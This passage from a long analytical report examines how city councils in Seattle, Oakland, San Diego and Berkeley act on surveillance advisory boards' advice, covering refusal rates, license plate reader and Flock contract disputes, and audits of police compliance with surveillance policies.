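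| Oakland, 2021 | Police plate readers | Prohibit use for two years | Police kept using them; a later policy took effect in August 2024 |
| Oakland, 2021 | Cameras in Chinatown | Commission unwilling to recommend the grant | City withdrew the proposal |
| Seattle, 2024 | Street cameras and software for a real-time crime centre | No pilot of either | Council approved both |
| Oakland, 2025 | Police access to private cameras | Do not adopt the policy | Council approved it with limits on data sharing |

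Oakland's commission based its 2021 advice about license plate readers largely on the police's failure to carry out audits and file reports. The Urbanist reported that Seattle's working group didn't support deploying either technology in the city's 2024 pilot.

Every time a board opposed a police technology outright and the council then voted, the council approved it. This happened with Seattle's pilot, Oakland's private cameras, and, in 2023, San Diego's streetlight cameras. Boards had more success when they proposed a general ban themselves or objected early enough for the city to drop the plan.

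This sample is small and probably biased. It leaves out San Francisco, and it omits Berkeley's 2026 advice because the outcome isn't in these records. Disputes also attract more attention than agreement. For instance, Oakland's commission recommended a policy for the police DNA laboratory in October 2020 and the council adopted it two months later, but the case isn't well known. Counting every favourable recommendation would make councils appear to follow their boards nearly all the time, but that would be weak evidence of the boards' influence. A better test would compare the assessments of Seattle's 28 original technologies, whose reviews the city finished in 2024, with the ordinances the council passed. Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington, who served on the working group, told Southerland that the council often didn't accept the group's recommendations.

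### Who takes part in public comment

Boards are also supposed to bring in residents, especially those the police watch most. Seattle averaged nine commenters per technology across 17 reviews. The license plate readers drew 129 comments from two focus groups, five meetings and an online survey, though some people commented more than once.

On average, 48% of Seattle's commenters were white, 12% Asian, 11% Black and 1% Hispanic. The city's population was about 64% white, 15% Asian, 7% Black and 7% Hispanic. Hispanic residents were largely missing from the comments, while Black residents were somewhat overrepresented. But the city's review concluded that most participants were white and lived outside the neighbourhoods where the city worried about excessive surveillance. They also tended to ask about security and how the technology worked, rather than about civil liberties.

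Oakland's meetings attract even fewer people. The minutes for April, May and June 2025 name four public speakers, two of whom represented business organisations and supported the police camera proposal.

People turn up in larger numbers when a council is about to vote. Seattle's council heard three hours of comment from more than 100 people before it expanded the cameras in September 2025, and most of them opposed the expansion, according to KUOW's *Seattle expands video surveillance despite public concerns about potential abuse*. The council approved the expansion 7–2. By that stage the police had chosen the technology and written the rules, so residents could do little except urge the council to approve or reject the plan.

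### Should the advice bind?

Supporters of council control can argue that elected members answer to voters for crime as well as for privacy. Oakland chooses commissioners for their interest in privacy, which makes sense for an adviser but would be an odd way to choose the final decision-maker. "Most people I talk to want these tools," Seattle councilmember Kettle said in Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025). Neither the people he talks to nor those who attend hearings are a representative sample of the city. A former councilmember told a later meeting that cameras had reassured elderly residents of the Chinatown-International District.

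Voters can also change the policy. The Urbanist reported that Seattle's next mayor, Wilson, paused the camera expansion. An unelected board with a veto would be harder to remove if residents disagreed with it.

Southerland's case against the present arrangement draws on three tests from the legal scholars K. Sabeel Rahman and Jocelyn Simonson: how much authority a body has, who sits on it, and when it can act. The boards do worst on authority. Councils can ignore them without giving reasons, and Seattle's ordinance doesn't set a standard that a technology must meet. Timing is also a problem, because the boards have spent much of their effort on tools the police already use, which are easier to approve than to take away.

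These are good arguments for requiring councils to respond to advice, but weaker ones for letting boards decide. Seattle already requires its chief technology officer to explain, in a yearly equity report, any disagreement with the working group's recommendations. The council could do the same when it votes. It would still make the final decision, but would have to explain, for example, why the police need 90 days of license plate data when its advisers think two days are enough.

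Written reasons wouldn't solve the boards' lack of capacity. Lee told Southerland that checking the police reports for errors took time and expertise. Michelle Merriweather, another member of the group, said the process would be little more than a "rubber stamp" without expertise like Lee's. The ACLU could afford to let an employee do this unpaid work, but many neighbourhood organisations can't. Paying members and giving them technical staff would let more of those organisations take part without reducing the council's power.

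## How often councils refuse a surveillance technology

Councils with a surveillance ordinance have approved nearly every technology they have voted on. The main exception is San Diego, whose council ended police use of plate readers and streetlight cameras in November 2026, three years after approving both.

### Calculating the rate

Only final decisions count towards a refusal rate. By September 2021, for example, Seattle's council had approved eight of the 17 police technologies on the city's list, refused none and made no decision on the other nine. Its refusal rate was therefore 0% (0 of 8). Dividing the eight approvals by all 17 technologies would give an approval rate of 47%, which could wrongly suggest that the council had refused about half of them.

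Eight decisions are a small sample. A council that refused 30% of proposals on average, and decided each one independently, would still approve eight in a row about 6% of the time (0.7 to the power of eight). It would approve four in a row 24% of the time, so Berkeley's four approvals in the early years of its ordinance are weak evidence on their own. It would approve 12 in a row, the two cities' combined total, only about 1% of the time.

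| City and period | Final decisions | Refusals | Refusal rate | Left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, to September 2021 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 9 undecided |
| Berkeley, early years | 4 | 0 | 0% | Not known |
| San Diego, August 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0% | None |
| San Diego, December 2025 (renewals) | 54 | 0 | 0% | None |
| Berkeley, May 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 1 sent back to committee |
| San Diego, November 2026 (renewals) | About 54 | 2 | About 4% | None known |

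Seattle's council approved four more police proposals in 2024 and 2025, for plate readers, street cameras and crime-centre software, bringing the count to 12 decisions with no refusals. The full number of decisions must be higher, because this count leaves out the outcomes for the nine technologies that were still waiting in 2021.

Calculating a full refusal rate would require counting every resolution since 2018 in Oakland and since 2019 in San Francisco, leaving out the policies still in San Francisco's backlog. San Francisco's leaders have mostly supported license plate readers, and the mayor and many other officials still backed them in October 2026, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*. The city announced a network of about 400 cameras in 2024, and its contract with Flock comes up for renewal in February 2027.

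### San Diego's cameras, 2023 to 2026

San Diego's first streetlight camera network, with about 3,000 cameras, stopped operating in 2020 after protests, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant rights group opposed to the cameras. In 2023 the police asked for a new network on 500 streetlights, this time with license plate readers. The city's Privacy Advisory Board, formed that March, received the proposal in April.

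*San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, a draft memo for a vote by the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, recommended rejecting the proposals for both smart streetlights and plate readers as written. The police hadn't said which company would supply the plate readers, and had named the streetlight supplier only on 30 May. They gave no evidence of effectiveness beyond success stories and a list of other places with similar equipment. When the board asked about alternatives, the police replied that jurors had come to expect video evidence, although the police department's own policy didn't mention this as a purpose. The planned locations were also hard to explain, since the council district with the second-lowest number of crimes in the city was due to get the third-highest number of devices.

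In June, the board advised the council not to go ahead. In August, the council approved the streetlight cameras 7–2 and the plate readers 6–3, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*. The extra vote against the plate readers came from a councilmember who feared that immigration authorities could get the data. The city could keep video for 15 days and plate records for 30.

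Members of the majority argued that the city had followed its new ordinance and that the ordinance was working as intended. But the board had objected because the police hadn't supplied information that the ordinance requires. The council had the final say on that disagreement, and it voted for the cameras. The existence of a procedure became one of the reasons to approve, roughly as groups such as Stop LAPD Spying had predicted.

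San Diego's ordinance also requires a yearly review of approved technologies. In November 2025 the city's Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the city stop using plate readers until the police had fixed several problems. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) asked for a written statement from Flock, which ran the plate readers, that it had followed the use policy and that nobody had received data beyond what the police had reported. The board also wanted someone qualified to read Flock's security audits. Nobody at the city appeared to be doing so, and the audit report Flock had supplied didn't cover privacy.

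A month later, the council considered the police department's 54 technologies in a single resolution, listed in the San Diego City Council's *The People's Business* (2025). It approved all 54. The vote on the plate readers was 5–3 with one abstention, Times of San Diego reported. The police chief told the council that his department had expanded its audits and tightened its data-sharing rules after months of work with the board. Councilmember Raul Campillo thought the policy protected data better than almost anyone in the room protected their own data.

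The board gave much the same advice in April 2026, when members voted unanimously to accept 53 of the technologies and to reject plate readers until the police fully addressed the board's recommendations (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Special Meeting*, 2026). The council nevertheless kept plate readers in the budget it passed in June (Gotta, *Mayor Gloria to sign City Council-passed budget, despite reservations*, 2026).

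The contract then lost support quickly. Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for it, withdrew his support in October because residents feared that the cameras were helping immigration raids. A committee voted that month to end the contract, although the mayor could still veto the decision, according to *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (Bowen, 2026). On 12 November news broke that the police had used plate readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly in a relationship. Campillo and another supporter, Marni von Wilpert, changed sides, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. The mayor had said in October that limiting plate readers would make life easier for criminals. He now promised not to veto the decision, according to PANA's *San Diego City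 Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), reposted from the broadcaster KPBS.

San Diego's council president brought the yearly review forward from December to 16 November. At that meeting the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw authorisation for plate readers, and 5–2 to withdraw it for the streetlight cameras. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the council kept dozens of other police technologies. By noon the next day, every police user except two administrators had lost access.

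The refusal rate for that night depends on the size of the list. If it was the same 54 technologies that the board had reviewed in April, the council refused 2 of 54, or 3.7%. If "dozens" meant as few as 24 besides the two refused, it refused 2 of 26, or 7.7%. But hardly anyone objected to most of the items on the list. The council voted on both streetlight cameras and plate readers in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and two of those six decisions were refusals, or 33%. The 33% rate is a better guide to what happens when residents fight a technology for years, though choosing the most disputed cases is bound to raise the rate.

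This vote was also an exception to the pattern of councils approving what their boards oppose. The board probably deserves some credit, but the council had ignored very similar advice 11 months earlier. Since then, the political climate around immigration had changed, and then a story about the police had come out. On the streetlight cameras, the council went further than its board, which had presumably accepted them in April among the other 53 technologies.

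The police didn't concede breaking any rule. They said investigating alleged misconduct by officers was an authorised use, and that they had used plate readers in six such investigations. In its 2023 draft memo, the board had complained that the list of permitted uses was open-ended and risked "scope creep". A tighter list might have prevented the investigation that eventually led to the police losing their plate readers.

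### Oakland's Flock contract

In 2025 Oakland's police asked for a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock for 290 license plate readers, 40 new cameras that can pan, tilt and zoom, and a platform that would connect privately owned cameras to the police network. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October. Members raised concerns about data sharing and questioned whether Flock could protect sensitive information, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*.

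The council's public safety committee then split 2–2 in November. The rules committee put the proposal on the full council's agenda, Piedmont Exedra reported. People following the proposal had expected the police to bring an amended version back to the public safety committee instead. The council heard 145 speakers on 16 December and approved the contract 7–1.

Rowena Brown had voted against the proposal in committee. Before the final vote, she and Charlene Wang, who had supported it, added safeguards against sharing data with agencies outside California and a requirement for five independent audits over the two years. Brown then voted in favour. The opposition in committee may have helped win these conditions, but the police got approval for all the cameras they asked for.

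The police had told the council that plate readers had led to 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles since July 2024. These numbers don't show how many of those arrests the police would have made without the cameras. Councilmember Janani Ramachandran said she was sceptical of Flock but had decided the city needed it. Others probably felt the same way, since the city had only 509 sworn officers and a study had said it should have 877.

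In August 2026 the city still had not signed the contract for the cameras, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), an interview with a local reporter who had been checking with the police since March. The existing plate readers kept running, perhaps under an older agreement with the state highway patrol, but the police had none of the additions they had called essential. The reporter didn't know why the contract was unsigned. One guess was that the city was waiting for the result of a lawsuit over the system. This case still counts as an approval in a refusal rate, although opponents had by then got much of what they wanted.

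### Berkeley's split decision

On 7 May 2026, Berkeley's police brought the council use policies for drones, fixed cameras and community video streams. They also asked it to authorize four deals with Flock: up to $750,000 for drones, up to $600,000 for movable cameras, $75,000 for investigative software, and up to $660,000 to keep the plate readers running for up to four years.

The Berkeley City Council met for six hours and heard from 156 people. Its *Annotated Agenda* (2026) records that the council split the main motion in two. It voted 8–1 to decline the full agreement with Flock, approve the drone and fixed-camera policies with amendments, and send the video streams back to a committee. It voted 5–4 to extend the plate readers for only 12 months, for up to $200,000, and to ask staff to seek competing bids for everything in the package.

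Some of the conditions were strict. The police may use drones against violence at a mass gathering only if they have probable cause of a felony and there is an active threat of serious injury. At least 30 days before the extension ends, staff must assess whether the plate readers work and whether the police have complied with the rules. The council also told negotiators to explore a penalty of $290,000 for each violation of the contract.

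The council refused neither of the two use policies it decided on and left a third undecided, so its refusal rate by policy was 0%. But it withheld authority for three of the four purchases and shortened the fourth deal, and the police left the meeting without money for drones, movable cameras or new software.

Another company could still win the bidding and supply much the same equipment, so this was not quite a rejection of the equipment itself. The council also took no action on the Peace and Justice Commission's proposal to cancel the city's Flock contracts for images and video. But the Police Accountability Board had advised the council in March to approve two camera programmes only with changes, and the council approved nothing in the May package as the police had written it.

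### What the count leaves out

Proposals that are withdrawn, such as the plan for cameras in Oakland's Chinatown, end the same way as refused ones but aren't counted in the refusal rate. Counting the Chinatown plan as a refusal would be unfair to the council, which might have approved it.

Bans like Oakland's on predictive policing and biometric surveillance are even harder to count in a refusal rate. A ban works as a refusal of every future proposal of that kind, but those proposals are never counted because no agency can make them. A council that bans the most intrusive tools and approves all the milder ones will therefore have the same refusal rate, zero, as a council that approves everything. Southerland, writing before the votes of 2026, found little evidence that the ordinances had been central to stopping police technologies, apart from bans like Oakland's.

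The refusal rate also doesn't count changes made to a proposal before the vote. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report 2025* (2026) credits the department's work with the board for new safeguards in the plate reader policy. The police had an interest in saying so because they were trying to keep the technology, but the board also thanked them for their cooperation in a November 2025 memo that recommended ending the use of plate readers.

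Nobody can directly count the proposals that agencies never made. A police chief who expects a hostile hearing may decide not to ask for a tool, or may ask for a cheaper and less intrusive version. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by comparing what similar police departments bought in cities with and without an ordinance. If departments facing a council vote bought noticeably less, the ordinances had an effect that refusal rates don't measure.

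Other omissions make councils look stricter than they are. Councils can't refuse a tool that never goes through the review procedure. San Diego's police had arranged a trial of Nova, Flock's investigative software, and in April 2026 the city attorney told the board that the trial wasn't a surveillance technology for it to review. Agencies can also keep using older equipment while they wait for a decision, and StateScoop reported that San Diego had more than 300 technologies to review when it extended its deadline.

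Officials can also hold back a technology after the council votes. Seattle's mayor paused an approved camera expansion, and Oakland's officials left a contract unsigned. Both decisions kept cameras off the streets, though neither was a refusal by the council.

### Does a low rate mean a weak check?

People have argued over the same question about the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents inside the country. In 2012 the government made 1,789 applications that included requests for electronic surveillance. It withdrew one, and the court refused none. Judges modified 40 of the proposed orders, about 2%, according to the Justice Department's annual report to Congress. After Edward Snowden leaked details of the government's surveillance programmes in 2013, critics called the court a rubber stamp.

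Reggie Walton, presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2013 that the statistics covered only final applications. The court's lawyers read a draft first and told the government about any problems, and the government often changed or dropped its request after learning a judge was unlikely to approve it. The court then kept its own count from July to September 2013. Walton reported to the committee in October that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted.

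The court therefore changed about a quarter of the applications it received, roughly ten times the share the annual report suggested, even though it almost never refused one. The two figures cover different periods and use different definitions, but most of the gap probably comes from changes made before the final application. For the same reason, a low refusal rate alone doesn't show that a city council is a weak check.

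Frequent changes don't show that a check is strong either, because judges can correct many details in individual requests and still approve a programme they should have refused. The court counted its own changes, and outsiders couldn't see the applications to judge how much any change mattered. Some changes were to the information the government supplied, not to the powers it received. The same court had also repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law didn't authorise this collection.

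Cities hold their hearings in public, so anyone can compare what an agency asked for with what it got. Seattle's 2021 approval of plate readers looks weak on this test because the council left the retention period unchanged. San Diego's 2023 approval also looks weak, given how much information the board said was missing. Oakland's council added audits and limits on sharing in 2025 but approved the same equipment. Berkeley's council changed both policies it approved in 2026 and held back most of the money.

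Councils may also refuse few requests because they agree with the police. A judge on the surveillance court has to apply a legal standard to each request, whereas a councillor weighs the benefits and drawbacks for a whole city. Many councillors, like many of their voters, want what the police want. A council that agrees with the police could read every report in full and still approve nearly everything. The ordinance would still have given residents better information and a chance to object, and it would be odd to blame the procedure for the low refusal rate.

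### Cities without an ordinance

The many decisions cities made about Flock in 2025 and 2026 don't suggest that cities with an ordinance dropped plate readers more readily than cities without one. This is a rough test, but it doesn't support the idea that ordinances make it easier to refuse a technology.

Mountain View, California, has no surveillance ordinance, but its officials voted to end the city's Flock contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access its data without the police department's knowledge, according to Local News Matters. Richmond and Santa Cruz shut down their Flock cameras in late 2025. Santa Barbara's council voted to end its contract in August 2026 (Bendell, 2026, *Santa Barbara City ends contract with Flock, A.S. condemns local use*). These three cities and the other places below also appear to have no surveillance ordinance.

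Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, went further and rejected a replacement for Flock. In September 2026, as the city's Flock contract was about to expire, the police proposed a Motorola system with 24 cameras instead of 34. Staff had looked for companies with a record of transparency and public dashboards. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that four council members rejected the contract and one abstained. One of the four, John Miki, trusted the police and wanted them to have good tools, but he said residents didn't trust the companies that gathered the data or the people who might get hold of it.

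Other councils kept their cameras. Alameda County's supervisors voted 3–2 in June 2026 to extend their Flock contract (KTVU, *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension*, 2026). Oklahoma City's council voted 5–3 in August to renew its contract, even though the police had disclosed two cases of misuse by officers (Frank, *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns*, 2026). The council also imposed oversight on the company for the first time (Smothers, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*, 2026).

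Of these seven places, five stopped using Flock and two kept it. Among the four cities with ordinances, San Diego stopped, Berkeley and San Francisco continued, and Oakland approved a larger system. The sample is far too small and uneven to show that ordinances make refusal less likely. Local reporters are more likely to cover a cancelled contract than a routine renewal, and the cities with ordinances are mostly larger and may have more crime. But these cases do show that a council can drop a surveillance technology without a special law, because it already controls the budget. An expiring contract also forces a decision.

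An ordinance may still affect exactly what a council decides. Fresno's council replaced its Flock cameras with Axon plate readers in December 2026 despite objections from residents, according to Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*. Changing suppliers may solve a problem with one company's data sharing, but the police still have a record of where people drive. San Diego's council withdrew its authorisation for the technology itself, so the police would need a new approval before buying plate readers from any company. Albany got a similar result through an ordinary contract vote, though a future council could approve a different contract without first approving a use policy.

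Ending a contract doesn't always end the surveillance on schedule. In August 2026, residents of El Cerrito, a city near Berkeley, were still demanding that Flock remove cameras after the deadline had passed (Bailey, 2026, *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*).

The most striking reversals came after an audit in Mountain View and a news story about an internal investigation in San Diego revealed how police or outside agencies had used the data. Neither council could have known this when it first approved the cameras, even from a careful reading of the proposal.

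## Reporting, audits and compliance after approval

A surveillance ordinance is supposed to make agencies disclose how they use their tools, so that the public doesn't have to learn it from a scandal, as it did in San Diego. After a council approves a use policy, the agency must report regularly on the technology, and in some cities an auditor has to check.

An agency can comply with these duties in three ways: by filing its reports on time, by including enough information for a reader to judge the technology, and by using the technology as its policy says. Doing one doesn't guarantee the others. A police department could file its report on time but write only that officers followed the policy, without anyone having checked. San Francisco's auditors have measured whether reports arrive on time, and both they and San Diego's advisory board have judged whether the reports are informative. There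 have been far fewer tests of whether agencies follow their policies, and the most detailed ones come from Seattle.

### What agencies must do

The duties begin with an inventory. San Francisco's departments had to list all their surveillance technology by 29 August 2019, and the city's technology committee published the list. Seattle also screens new purchases. The Seattle Privacy Office's *Q2 2026 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* covers 104 technologies and projects. The office decided that one needed a new impact report and that 13 were either covered by existing reports or exempt. The other 90 apparently fell outside the ordinance.

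These decisions matter because a tool that isn't on the list needs no report or audit. In September 2024, Seattle's information technology department decided that several tools on the list weren't surveillance technologies. They included the fire department's dispatch system and its cameras for hazardous materials and emergency scenes (Stepper and Alderson, 2024, *2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review*). The decision may well have been right, since firefighters don't use these cameras to watch people, but it also ended outside checks on the tools, because the City Auditor stopped reviewing them and closed the recommendations it had made about them.

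San Francisco's ordinance originally required departments to report on each technology by 1 November every year, including on whether it worked. Since December 2024, departments have only had to file one combined report every two years. They must also post their use policies and reports online, along with a description of how they dealt with complaints. The Fire Department's *Surveillance Technology Reports* page, for example, has drone reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

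In San Francisco, a department that uses surveillance technology under the emergency exception, called exigent use, must stop within seven days and report in writing to the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, within 60 days. The Controller, the city's chief financial officer and auditor, must audit the use of surveillance technology every year.

### San Francisco's audit

The San Francisco Controller's Office published the most detailed check on these duties, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, in October 2025. It covers reports from 2022 and 2023, so the supervisors learned about weak reports nearly two years after departments had filed the later ones. The Controller's Office isn't completely independent of the process it audited, because one of its employees sits on the advisory board that reviews departments' drafts.

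The auditors used two convenience samples, picking cases that were practical to examine instead of drawing them at random. They tested the approval procedure at 11 of the 22 departments with approved use policies. They tested yearly reporting at 12 departments whose policies the supervisors had approved in 2021, and which therefore owed reports in both 2022 and 2023. They looked at one technology from each department.

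This limits what the results can show about the whole city. Taking one technology from each department also gives the police, who have many technologies, the same weight as a department with a single set of security cameras.

The auditors counted 53 approved use policies in August 2024. They also found 31 technologies in use since before the 2019 ordinance that still had no approved policy. The police owned 22 of these, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The technology committee blamed a lack of staff, differences in departments' capacity and the pandemic. The missing police policies led to a lawsuit against the city.

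The 53 are policy documents and the 31 are tools, so adding them together does not give a valid share of technologies without a policy (31 of 84, or 37%). One document can cover several tools, as the New York police's camera policy did. The 53 can also include policies for equipment that the city bought after 2019, while all 31 tools are older. A valid rate would divide the 31 by the number of pre-existing technologies that needed a policy.

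### Do agencies file on time?

Departments had filed their yearly reports on time for all 12 technologies in the sample, but the sample was small. If 20% of the city's technologies had late reports, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 7% of the time. The auditors didn't choose their sample randomly, so it is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

Compliance was worse for reports on exigent use. The auditors found six, all from the police. Two were late, one by eight days and the other by 45. The police explained that one was the first such report they had written, and that staff weren't sure whether the ordinance covered the incident in the other. The auditors considered both explanations reasonable.

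Two of the six reports were late, but those six are only the ones the police chose to post online. San Francisco doesn't require departments to post these reports and has no central record of emergency uses. The auditors didn't investigate whether other departments had any such uses. This method couldn't detect an emergency use that nobody reported, which would be the worst failure.

Most of the 11 departments sampled had broken some of the ordinance's procedural rules before approval. The auditors seem inconsistent about how much this matters. They call the lapses largely harmless, because a proposed policy also appears on the supervisors' website as a draft ordinance, and the full board can't vote on it for at least 30 days. But elsewhere they complain that missing or late posts deprive people of the chance to comment. The first view is much more convincing for policies awaiting a vote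 than for yearly reports and reports of exigent use, which aren't draft ordinances and don't go through the same process.

Nobody in San Francisco had the job of noticing missed deadlines and missing reports. The technology committee helped departments write policies, but the ordinance didn't give it authority to monitor whether they complied with the reporting rules. The committee got no extra money for the work and assigned one full-time employee to it. Departments investigated complaints against themselves, and if a department left a complaint out of its report, neither the supervisors nor the public could find out.

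In September 2025, just before the audit came out, the City Administrator named the committee as the body that can issue standards and guidelines for departments. That authority does not by itself include checking whether departments follow them. The City Administrator also promised to decide by June 2026 whether the committee had enough staff and money to administer the ordinance.

### Are the reports informative?

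San Francisco's auditors found several reports that were submitted on time but contained almost no information. In its report on drones, the fire department stated only that "The technology has been used according to policy", without mentioning what it had used them for. The homelessness department wrote that its security cameras had been effective but gave no data. The police reported how many alerts their gunshot sensors had produced but not how many were accurate, although San Jose publishes both. The auditors gave examples of weak reports but didn't count them, so the share of the 12 that were uninformative isn't known.

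San Diego's police wrote longer reports, but these had a similar weakness. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2025) reviewed one that April and recommended that the council approve it with changes. For most technologies, the police had written that there were "no reported violations" of the policy. After questioning them, the board concluded that no rigorous or independent review supported these statements. Supervisors inspected their own staff. The police also wrote that they had received no complaints about most of the tools, although many residents had voiced concerns at the board's March meeting.

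The board drew up minimum standards for an audit. Each technology needs written procedures, and inspectors can't supervise the people they inspect. The police should set the sample size in advance so that they can estimate how common a problem is among all searches. When they find a violation, they should look for its cause instead of dismissing it as a one-off. San Francisco's own audit would meet most of these standards, but not the one on sampling, because it used convenience samples.

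The board also asked for each technology's cost, how often officers used it, how many arrests or prosecutions resulted, and how often the department or a court refused a request to use it. The number of refusals would be particularly useful because, if officers make thousands of requests and none is refused, either all of them are proper or nobody is examining them closely.

The board's use of the police figures is less convincing. The police had searched the plate reader database more than 140,000 times in a year and obtained usable information in 294 investigations. The board divided one number by the other and concluded that only 0.2% of searches had helped. But one investigation may take hundreds of searches, so this is the same mistake as dividing policies by technologies. To calculate a success rate, the board would need the number of investigations in which officers ran a search. The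 police should have reported that number, and the board was right that the published figures couldn't show whether the plate readers were worth their cost.

Some of what the board learned did point to specific problems:

- The police had shared plate data with out-of-state and federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection. California's justice department had advised in 2023 that state law doesn't permit this.
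- They had flown drones at three demonstrations.
- They had cited "exigent circumstances" to move some streetlight cameras to neighbourhoods outside the original plan, without identifying a clear threat.
- They refused to disclose how many trail cameras and covert recording devices they owned, so the board couldn't work out what these cost.

The board asked the council to halt all use of plate data until the police changed their rules on storage, access, audits and sharing. The plate readers kept running, and the council renewed them that December.

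Oakland's law gives agencies a fixed list of questions to answer, which makes it harder to file an empty report. The papers for the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's June 2026 meeting include the police crime laboratory's report on its DNA equipment for the previous year. The laboratory handled 414 requests, which the report divides by type of crime, with 208 for sexual assault or kidnapping and 97 for homicide or attempted homicide. The laboratory gave case files to the district attorney in 43 cases, and the report lists what each instrument cost to buy and maintain.

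A reader can check some of these figures. The counts by type of crime add up to 414. But the laboratory also reported 239 matches in a national DNA database and described only 128 of them: 66 to named people, four to unsolved cases and 58 to solved ones. The other 111 may belong to a category the laboratory left out, or one of the numbers may be wrong. A commissioner could ask about this at the meeting, whereas the San Francisco fire department's one sentence on drones gave nobody enough detail to ask a useful question.

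The laboratory's statement that it found no violations is much harder to check. It had staff sign a promise to follow the policy, asked its customers for feedback and encouraged employees to report incidents. These steps are sensible, but none of them involves an outside review of the records. Two months earlier, the commission had reviewed a report on pen registers, which show whom a phone communicates with but not what is said. At that meeting the police agreed to add a line saying they had found no violations. The commission then voted 6–0 to recommend the report to the council, with a finding that civil liberties were safe.

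Oakland's commission also reviews each police request for footage from the cameras that the public works department uses to catch illegal dumping. Its June agenda included requests for footage from several of these cameras after a fatal hit-and-run in April. Commissioners can check a single request against the policy, which they can't do with a yearly total.

### Do agencies follow their policies?

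To check whether a department follows its policy, an auditor compares the policy's rules with logs, recordings and other records. New York's Inspector General couldn't do this in 2022 because the police policies were too vague to test. Seattle's impact reports and procedures are more specific, and its ordinance requires a yearly review of how departments use their surveillance tools. The City Auditor reviews most departments, and the Office of Inspector General reviews the police.

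The *2024 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Bland and Thakorlal, 2025) was the most thorough of these tests. It examined the transportation department's traffic cameras for the City Auditor and rated the department not in compliance in four of six areas. The department passed only on its handling of complaints and its cost records. The table shows the main findings.

| Rule | What the auditors found for 2024 |
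|---|---|
| Delete recordings within 10 business days | Staff deleted four of seven on time; the slowest took 20 days |
| Keep access logs for six years | No logs from January to July |
| Only authorised people may log in | 96 logins by an account called "user", and 10 by an unknown account from an unlisted computer |
| Update the impact report, with council approval, before a material change | Three pilots with AI software ran without an update |
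| Record why each new camera goes where it does | No reasons on file until the auditors asked in 2025 |

The auditors didn't find that anyone had used the cameras to spy on people. But they had no access logs for more than half the year and couldn't identify everyone in the logs that remained, so they couldn't rule it out either. The rating "not in compliance" covers both serious and minor failures. The city failed on data sharing, for example, because its website had an old version of the impact report.

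The department had told the auditors in earlier years that it was dealing with several of these problems. In 2022 it reported that it had started recording the reasons for camera locations, but it had only added a section for this to its policy, which staff never used. In 2023 it reported a new schedule for keeping access logs but didn't follow it. The auditors had also accepted the department's word in 2022 that it was working with cybersecurity experts, and marked the related recommendation as done. Two years later they found significant security problems. Auditors who accept a department's description of its own progress don't find out whether its practices have changed.

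The department agreed with all eight new recommendations and planned to complete four by the end of 2025. It also told Axios, in *How Seattle's surveillance could threaten its safe haven promises* (2025), that it was automating the deletion of recordings. The Seattle Office of City Auditor's *Status Report on Implementation of City Auditor Recommendations as of December 2025* lists two recommendations as complete, both about keeping the impact report on the city's website up to date. The recommendations on logs, passwords and camera locations were still pending.

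Police tools have been harder to test. The Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (2025) looked at the plate readers on parking enforcement vehicles. The approved impact report put the number of these vehicles at eight, but the police had 15. The police agreed to correct the number but didn't consider the change material, so they planned to notify the council instead of asking for a vote. They did no internal audits of the plate readers in 2024.

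The police policy requires staff to delete most parking records after 24 hours, with an exception for "parking enforcement action". Some officers kept records for 72 hours to catch cars parked too long. The Inspector General couldn't tell whether this broke the rule, because the policy doesn't define the exception.

The Inspector General also wanted to know whether the plate readers affected some neighbourhoods more than others. Five of the city's 58 neighbourhoods accounted for about half of the confirmed matches. But the police didn't have adequate records of where they had sent the vehicles, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether these neighbourhoods had more violations or just more patrols.

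The reviews can also take a long time. The Seattle Office of Inspector General's *OIG Reports* page lists a review of patrol cars' license plate readers that covers 2021 and 2022 and was published in September 2023. If officers had misused the readers in early 2021, residents might have waited more than two and a half years to read about it.

### Seattle's crime centre

In September 2026 the Inspector General reviewed the first year of Seattle's real-time crime centre, where analysts watch live cameras and search footage. According to KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026), analysts saved 1,659 clips as evidence in 2025, and 98% of that evidence related to high-priority calls or serious or violent crime. These uses match the purpose stated in the policy.

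But the 98% covers only the clips analysts saved, and an analyst who followed someone down the street out of curiosity would have no reason to save one. The policy forbids watching people without an incident to justify it, yet analysts could open any camera without entering a case number or a reason. The police therefore had no way to "prevent, control or audit improper use", according to the Inspector General, quoted in Through the Static's *OIG analysis of Seattle's surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026). Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for what analysts watched.

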